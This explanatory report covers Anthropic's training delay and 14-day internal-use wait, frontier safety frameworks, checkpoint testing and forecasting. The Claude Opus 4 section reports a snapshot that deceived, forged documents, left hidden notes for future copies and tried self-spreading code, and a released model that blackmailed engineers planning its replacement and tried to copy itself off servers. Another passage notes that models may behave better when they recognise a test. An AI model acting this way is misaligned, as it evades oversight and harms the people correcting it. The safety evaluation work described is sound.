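A company can postpone a training run without a law requiring it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones. There is a model to test only during the 14-day wait, because the other delay comes before training.

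### What stopped and what continued

Anthropic now plans to start pretraining its next frontier Claude model in January instead of November, so that it can improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions and values. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

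The pretraining delay doesn't cover the rest of Anthropic's research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Engineers could therefore still run experiments and give existing models more post-training. Customers also kept the current Claude models. Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

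In the preceding months, Anthropic had reassigned dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. Nolan reports that the company is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

The 14-day wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. It applies to each model that advances the frontier and starts when training ends. Amodei calls it an experiment. His wording rules out only using the new model for research to make future models more capable, so during the two weeks staff could still use it for safety research and continue capabilities research with older models.

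### The longer wait that Amodei wants in law

Amodei wants legislation to make all frontier AI companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, and to let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. He describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At the harmless end, AI companies have for years used models to write code that filters data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks models can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let them. A waiting period limits how fast the cycle can run, and lawmakers don't have to list which uses of AI in research are acceptable.

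The wait is one of five measures Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would also have to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. Finally, the government could block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that this power would cover training as well as deployment. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, a company that has given notice of a training run can go ahead without waiting for a reply.

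The proposed law would leave states free to go further in most areas, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with Amodei on both points.

Anthropic's own delay is less than a quarter of the shortest delay it recommends for everyone. Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that Amodei won't adopt the longer delay without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same.

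### What the delays cost

The cost of the training delay does not seem to be public, but Anthropic's accounts give a rough indication of its scale. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter to September, or about $4.6 billion every six weeks. If it had reserved a tenth of that for the new run, the delay would have freed about $460 million worth of computing. Little of this is wasted as long as Anthropic uses the chips for other work.

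The delay may also postpone income. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the same quarter, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would raise revenue by a tenth, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $780 million in sales. This tenth and the earlier one are invented, and the true figures could be several times larger or smaller. The 14-day wait probably costs less per model, because the company can still prepare the model for customers while its researchers use the previous one.

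Anthropic could also lose ground to its rivals. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". Six weeks is about half the three-month gap that Moonshot claims between its open model K3.1 Pro and the closed models ahead of it, and the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI may be even smaller. But starting a training run six weeks late doesn't have to delay the model by six weeks, because researchers can use the time to improve the run's design.

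Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, and Europa Press' *Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (2026) reported a 12% gain later that day. The shares had been trading for only 11 days and had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). The rise is weak evidence that investors like safety delays. Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption spread over the same weekend and may also have affected the price. Still, the rise suggests that a listed company can announce a short delay without alarming its shareholders.

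### Delaying before there is anything to test

Postponing a training run discards no finished work. There are no weights to delete, the preparatory experiments are still useful, and the company can later use the same plan or a better one. In the earlier formula, K includes only the losses from waiting.

But Anthropic had no test results for the model and had to rely on what it knew about earlier models and its own weaknesses. A company takes this kind of precaution whether or not the model would turn out to be dangerous. The value of the delay depends almost entirely on what the staff achieve during it.

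A delay before training is a good time to work on security. A company can hire people to try to break into its systems, and it needs to fix whatever they find before the new weights exist, because it can't take back stolen weights. Alignment is harder to judge in advance. Researchers can try a new training method on small or older models, but they won't know whether it works on the next model until they have trained it.

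By the time the 14-day wait begins, Anthropic has paid for the training and can test the finished model. If the tests go badly, it can keep the model out of its research for longer without losing the weights. However, its commitment expires after a fixed number of days, regardless of the test results.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post from a few weeks earlier, proposes tying the wait more closely to testing. A developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. For a set number of days after that, the developer could use the checkpoint internally only for safety testing. The fingerprint would let the auditor confirm that the developer later uses the same weights it tested. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems take longer to find, such as those that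 appear only when many copies of a model work together or when one works on a long task.

The post also rejects blocking the training of the next checkpoint during the wait, for two reasons. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, since each submission would stop their training. They would also keep improving their algorithms while they waited, so the next run would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic's training delay avoids the first problem, since it doesn't depend on submitting anything, but not the second.

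### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as controlling when AI above a certain level of capability is developed. The group, which forecasts AI progress, has a computer model of how AI might speed up AI research. Researchers have used this model to estimate how long Anthropic's measures would delay various milestones. Their results look comparable but depend on different assumptions.

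For the training delay, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) assumes that the company delays one pretraining run by six weeks and continues its other research. The median estimate is that this postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

For the waits before internal use, Lifland measures two other milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. He assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. He assumes that the company keeps to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research.

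In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's latest model but measure the delay until superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They assume that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

| Measure | Calculation | Milestone | Postponement |
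|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run six weeks late | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | AI research automated | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
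| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | AI research automated | About 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Nearly all white-collar work automated | About 3.5 to 5 months |

All these figures are best read as delays at a leading company that obeys the rule. If Anthropic waits and a close rival doesn't, the rival may reach the milestone first, and the world would then gain less time than the delay listed in the table.

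A 14-day wait can postpone a milestone by more than 14 days because the company repeats it for each model. Suppose each new model makes research g times as fast as the one before. During a wait of w days, researchers work at the old speed, which sets them back by w × (1 − 1/g) days of work at the new speed. If each model doubles the speed, a 14-day wait delays research by 7 days, and six such waits delay it by 42. Häggström's rough calculation also uses six generations but assumes that research makes no progress during the waits, so he gets 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days is lower mainly because the older model remains so useful during the waits.

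The table makes waiting before internal use look much more effective than waiting before training, partly because Anthropic has postponed only one run, whereas the other rows assume a wait for every model over a long period. Six weeks of delay before pretraining postpones a milestone by less than three days, while two weeks before each model's internal use postpones one by a month. With six models, Lifland's four-week postponement would take 84 days of waiting, so each day of waiting would postpone the milestone by a third of a day, compared with about a seventeenth for the training delay. With 20 models, the third would fall to a tenth, which is not far above a seventeenth. Nobody seems to have published a fair test, which would delay either the training or the internal use of every model by the same number of days and measure the same milestone.

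The models do give a plausible reason to delay internal use rather than training if the aim is to slow progress. Most research continues while a pretraining run is on hold, but delaying internal use keeps researchers from using their best tool, the newest model. The argument gets stronger as AI does more of the research, and it would fail if the newest model contributed little.

However, the stated purpose of the training delay was not to slow progress. If 100 extra people make the weights much harder to steal, the six-week delay could be worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days. These calculations omit that benefit. The low estimate also suggests that Anthropic will lose little of its lead, despite the length of the delay.

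The underlying forecasts are also uncertain. The AI Futures Project first based its model on the length of coding tasks AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that this method has "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what task length would amount to fully automated coding. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up software engineers.

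Another LessWrong post, *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), varies how quickly AI learns to judge whether an experiment's results will hold up in real use. If this skill improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the altered model predicts that AI will be able to automate nearly all white-collar work in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. This 20-month difference is far larger than any postponement in the table. The estimated postponements may be more reliable than the dates, because the same errors affect the forecasts with and without a wait, but they are still rough.

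### The dispute over delaying alone

Many critics who want AI to slow down think Amodei is offering far too little. In September he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock reply that his proposals wouldn't gain that much time, even if a year or two were enough. Lifland thinks it would take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

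Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but the new essay made him think the figure was closer to 85. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

Others think a company that stops alone only helps its competitors. Four weeks before the announcement, Decker (2026) argued in *Three Points About AI Safety* that companies need a lead to take expensive precautions, and that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (The company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) Anthropic itself had earlier said, in a passage reproduced in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner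 is" without starting the wider deliberation it wanted. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slower pace as a gift to China.

This objection is stronger against longer delays. Suppose a company is L days ahead of its nearest rival and delays by D days, and the rival doesn't respond. If D is less than L, the first dangerous model arrives D days later. If D is greater than L, the rival builds it first, so the world gains only L days and has to rely on the rival's precautions. A 14-day wait for one model may be shorter than a company's lead, but repeated waits that add up to a month or more may not be.

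In autumn 2026 this became a dispute over "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander opposed it. His first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment (quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). If both fail, he wants to keep open the option of safety-minded companies building dangerous AI as far ahead of the others as they can, then using their lead to make it safe. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is in practice the same plan as that of people who simply want to win the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

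*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a more limited pause, in which a company would stop its frontier training runs, move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. The company could begin quickly because it could define the pause to suit its own teams, without negotiating a definition with others. Irving doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause only if others do, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. Anthropic's training delay is similarly limited and also moves staff to safety work. But the company postponed only one run, and its decision to resume depends on its own progress rather than on whether others join it.

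Amodei rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He responds to fears that slowing down would help China by arguing that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

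He argues for acting alone by describing what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company for that reason. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect. By this reasoning, a delay at one company can reduce the risk from others even if that company loses part of its lead.

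The best evidence for this comes from September, when Amodei, partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in, committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators with employee-like access. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) records that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Only three months earlier, in a report quoted by The Inquirer (2026), OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone". But evaluators don't slow a company down much, so Altman's promise is little evidence of whether OpenAI would postpone a training run. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's position at the front also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, and that a company can set an example without being in the lead, as Amodei concedes.

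Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that any company can be relied on to restrain the industry, and noted in September that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei had compared independent monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replied that bank supervision works only because regulators can impose serious penalties. Anthropic faces no penalty if it starts a training run before its security is ready or abandons the 14-day wait. Amodei's proposals would partly address this by making the wait a legal duty and letting a government block a training run.

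## Testing models before training is finished

Under a safety framework, test results are supposed to determine whether a company continues training or releasing a model, whereas Anthropic's 14-day wait ends on the same day whatever the tests find. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve companies that had published one. A company that tests a model partway through training can still save part of its training budget and change how the model turns out. Whether it does so depends on when its framework requires a test and what the company must do after a bad result.

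### When the companies have to test

The main documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | When a test or report is due | Result that triggers action | Can the result stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A report every 3 to 6 months, plus an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use is significantly riskier | Serious help with chemical or biological weapons, a capacity for sabotage, or AI doubling the pace of AI progress | Only in certain situations, which depend on competitors |
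| OpenAI | Before release, and for agents used only in-house if they substantially advance its capabilities | A rating of High or Critical in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Repeatedly during a model's life, and before release | Signs that the model is approaching a "critical capability level" | Possibly, at the company's discretion |

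OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all once tied tests to growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's first framework (OpenAI, 2023) called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled. Anthropic's trigger was fourfold growth and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. None of them seems to use such a trigger now, and none requires a test before training starts.

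Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risks. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when the temptation to hurry is greatest. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

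The 30-day rule also lets Anthropic's staff use a risky new model before the company has published anything about it. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review that takes place before internal deployment.

OpenAI defines a Critical rating in hacking as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with this rating in November 2026, so a Critical rating doesn't permanently rule out a release.

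In April 2025, OpenAI relaxed its rule against releasing any model above medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that it would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work. OpenAI has also added at least one check that comes before release. It says GPT-6 Astra had to go through an alignment evaluation that could block the model's internal use.

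Google DeepMind aims to detect dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life, using tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches them. Its first framework, from May 2024, listed pausing development as one possible response to an alert. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the current version, welcomes its stricter security but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

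The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring tests during training. Companies that sign it run light tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points based, for instance, on time, training compute or stage of development. They make a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and agree to continue developing it only if they judge the risks acceptable. But each company chooses its own trigger points and its own standard of acceptable risk. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law, but still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

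### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months to catch gains from post-training. It also required a sixfold safety buffer, so the tests were meant to flag a model at the level of ability it would reach with a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. A model just below that level could then grow fourfold in effective compute before its next test and still have at most two thirds (4/6) of the dangerous amount. Anthropic had committed not to continue training a model that needed stronger safeguards until those safeguards were in place.

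In a review of the buffer's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that it did not design its tests in one subject to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. Its latest tests were also three days late, and some lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but doubled the maximum interval for post-training gains to six months. It said the three-month interval had pushed its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. The company also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, which might miss new risks or give warnings too early. Its staff now had to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. This gave them more freedom to use good tests but made it harder for outsiders to see when the company had broken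 its own rule.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. It replaced the compute trigger with reports due at regular intervals, and the promise not to train without adequate safeguards with the two conditional promises about competitors. Its main reason was that one company cannot make AI safe by pausing on its own. If it paused while others continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

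A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic's staff had told the commenter for years that they might revise the policy as they learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting similar ones. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the Centre for the Governance of AI, is more forgiving. It favors a company being honest about its limits over leaving promises in place that it won't fulfill, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

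Testing on a fixed schedule also allows more growth between tests when progress speeds up. Anthropic gives the example of a developer that uses three times as much compute with algorithms three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows ninefold. If that takes a year, effective compute triples every six months, and six-monthly reports would be slightly more frequent than tests under the old rule, which were triggered by fourfold growth. If AI doubled the pace, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months and 81-fold in a year. The old rule would have required at least one test within those six months. The new rule requires Anthropic to publish an extra analysis only if it first decides that a model is significantly more capable or riskier.

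### Errors in testing a checkpoint

Post-training can add abilities that a checkpoint doesn't yet have, as OpenAI's reuse of GPT-4o showed. It also makes existing abilities easier to see. A model fresh from pretraining mostly continues whatever text it receives, so it may fail a test because it continues the question instead of answering it. Testers can briefly fine-tune the checkpoint first, but this will usually be cruder than the final model's post-training.

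A model can also do worse on a test than it could with help. Anthropic's review of its first year mentions two omitted techniques: letting the model reason step by step before answering, and letting it try several times and keeping the best attempt. If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A tester who allows one attempt would therefore probably record a failure on a task that an attacker would probably complete in ten attempts, provided the attacker can tell which one worked.

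Small numbers of attempts also cause errors. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in three of ten attempts, and a later checkpoint did so in six of ten. Two equally capable models would differ by at least that much roughly a quarter of the time. The later checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no earlier model had completed that attack.

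Anthropic reduced some of these errors when it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes tests on several snapshots, or checkpoints. Some had been through broad safety training. Others were "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests, so that a refusal couldn't hide an ability. Some snapshots did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or working independently, so Anthropic gave its decision-makers the highest score that any snapshot had reached in each area.

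An early test of ability is informative mainly when the model does well. If a half-trained model can break into a company's network, the finished one probably can too, but a model that fails may still gain the ability with further training. Tests of behaviour are harder to interpret, because later training may remove a bad habit or introduce one. A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic's August risk report lists this and the possibility that abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow as limitations of its evidence.

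Finding a dangerous ability early can save a lot of money and time. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train over 100 days, with the spending spread evenly. A company that finds the ability on day 40 and stops training saves $300 million. If it prefers to finish the model and needs 60 days to build safeguards, it can build them during the rest of training without delaying release. A company that finds the same ability on day 100 has already spent the full $500 million and has to hold the finished model back for 60 days while it builds the safeguards.

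Testing Astra before it was finished seems to have gained OpenAI time. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out the Critical level in hacking. By the time it described its preparations for releasing the model in September, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its hacking safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have planned some of this work anyway, but it knew from the early results which safeguards would matter most.

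### The early version of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for its tendency and ability to commit sabotage. In situations where deception would help achieve its goal, the snapshot deceived more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading computer programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice but advised against deploying that version, as Fortune (2025) reported.

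Anthropic largely agreed with Apollo's findings about the snapshot and traced much of the behaviour to the model being far too willing to follow harmful system prompts. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a business gives a model before customers use it, and most of Apollo's tests included one that told the model to pursue some goal at any cost. Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally left out a set of fine-tuning examples meant to teach the model to respond safely to harmful system prompts. The omission explained only part of the problem, and Anthropic needed further rounds of training to reduce it.

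According to a passage of the system card quoted by Willison, an early checkpoint also sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own research, probably because its pretraining data included published transcripts of those experiments. Testing the checkpoint revealed a mistake that nobody had noticed when choosing the data.

Anthropic ran its own tests, similar to Apollo's, and judged that the released model was only somewhat more worrying in these respects than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The released model still often resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario where engineers planned to replace it. It also generally continued trying to copy itself off Anthropic's servers once it believed it had begun a workable attempt.

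The early test was still worthwhile. Both the missing examples and the obedience to harmful instructions could be fixed in post-training, so Anthropic didn't have to repeat pretraining, which would have cost far more. If Apollo had first tested the model in the week before launch, Anthropic would have had to choose between delaying the launch and releasing a model that its contractor had advised against deploying.

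The evidence that the repair worked is weaker than the evidence of the fault. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic hadn't rehired Apollo to test the final version. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* raises the related problem that an obvious fault can hide subtler ones, because testers may attribute everything they see to the obvious one. Apollo might therefore have missed problems in the snapshot that would have been visible once Anthropic had corrected the model's excessive obedience. A second test by Apollo would have addressed both concerns and cost little compared with training the model.

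### A jump that testers did not expect

A company could avoid some of the difficulties of testing checkpoints if it could predict a model's abilities from earlier or smaller models, but a result from the AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that such predictions can be badly wrong. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's previous networks, it had many of the defences that experts recommend and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that the two newer OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

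| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said his team had expected the model to take much longer to breach the network.

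The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. So the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with Astra, or that the model would beat an alert security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by a security company, found that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit serious flaws in many targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Both findings can be true if Irregular's hardest targets were better protected than Zero Energy, but a company that had only one of the reports would get quite a different impression of the model from a company that had only the other.

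Irregular's tests may also explain why the jump was hard to predict. On narrow tasks, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already close to the newer one, GPT-6 Astra. Sol had an average success rate of 94% in simulating network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting flaws, while Astra reached 100% in both. In evading detection, Sol scored 51% and Astra 52%. The large differences appeared on harder, longer tasks.

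A small improvement on each step can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a long attack. If an attack has k steps, and a model completes each one with probability p and can't retry, its chance of completing the whole attack is p^k. The institute's earlier network, The Last Ones, required 32 steps. A model that completes each step 90% of the time would complete all 32 about 3% of the time, while at 99% per step it would do so about 72% of the time. Real attacks allow retries, and the steps aren't independent, so this isn't an estimate for Zero Energy. But it shows how a tester who records only whether the whole attack worked could see almost no successes from one model and frequent success from the next.

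In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that many apparently sudden gains in ability became gradual when they replaced all-or-nothing scores with scores that gave partial credit. Testers could therefore get more warning by counting how many steps a model completes. Counting steps is harder with a network like Zero Energy, where the designers planned no route and a model may find one they hadn't thought of. Testers also can't tell from partial credit how many correct steps are enough to be dangerous.

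### How far ahead researchers can predict

Developers can predict some things about a large model very accurately. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute to forecast GPT-4's final error at predicting text, and models trained with at most a thousandth to forecast its success rate on a set of programming problems. But OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict, and a regulator can't infer from a low error at predicting text whether a model can break into a hospital's network.

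A model's average score across many tasks is easier to forecast than its score on a single task. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen used weaker models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for a combined score on a large set of tasks, but by 18 points for individual tasks. Forecasting a dangerous ability is like forecasting an individual task, and an 18-point error could easily be the difference between a model that is useless to an attacker and one that works often enough to be useful.

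Fine-tuning small models on a task can give earlier warning that larger models will be able to do it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. In some cases, they could use this pattern to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability without fine-tuning. Anthropic's old interval between tests was also a fourfold increase in compute, so a company could in principle have used this method at one scheduled test to predict abilities that might appear by the next. The method would be less useful between generations of models, when effective compute grows much more and the training methods may change.

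A model's own checkpoints seem to be a better guide than the previous model. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy gave forecasters no reason to expect a perfect record from its successor. OpenAI's preliminary tests of the unfinished Astra in August pointed to the Critical level more than three months before the institute published evidence for it. However, a forecast of "cannot rule out" would have been correct whatever Astra turned out to be. To learn how reliable such warnings are, researchers would need to know how often companies issue them about models that prove harmless.

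Outside tests can come late in a model's development. The institute finished four days of tests on GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, only days before OpenAI launched the model, and published the result two weeks after the launch. The 12 runs were cheap, using about $2,000 worth of computing at the median cost, but building the network took far longer than running the test. Two models now beat the network every time, so it can distinguish between them only by speed and cost. The institute will need harder networks to test the next generation, and it can't know how hard until it sees what those models can do.

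### Acting on a forecast

Anthropic has already treated a forecast as enough reason to declare a threshold crossed. Its threshold for automating AI research can be met if AI doubles the pace of AI progress in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain.

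A company that waits for test scores to show faster progress will act late, since the research behind those scores is already finished. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold of a twofold acceleration by then. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in Anthropic's private report. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not reached the threshold.

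The data are much too rough to show whether a measured value of 1.97 is really below the threshold of 2, so it makes sense for Anthropic to consider its forecasts as well. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than tests. Anthropic had METR leave out its forecasts of how future models would perform because they might help competitors. The company also hasn't said publicly which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

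Meeting the threshold also doesn't force Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic is committed to plans such as better security and comprehensive logging of its AI development, and it told investors that it was still working out the implications. Its promise to delay development would apply if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model. Because OpenAI is so close behind, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it lacks this evidence and continue training.

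## Safeguards added after pretraining

A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model and still wants to sell the model has to keep customers from using that ability. It is too late to filter the pretraining data, but the company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also run classifiers on its servers to check what customers ask and what the model answers.

### Refusal training and classifiers

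Engineers can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it on examples of such requests paired with refusals. They can also use reinforcement learning, giving high scores for refusing dangerous requests and for answering harmless ones. Both methods change the model's weights, which adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. But a company that finds a gap in the refusals has to train the model again and check that the new training hasn't made it worse in other ways. Thomson Reuters' Snowdon, for example, became more politically neutral but less safe in the same round of training.

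A classifier scores each exchange for how dangerous it looks, and the system blocks the answer if the score passes a set limit. This doesn't change the model's weights. The company can change the limit immediately. It can also train a new classifier, which is usually much smaller than the main model, and install it on its servers within days, so that every customer's requests go through the new version.

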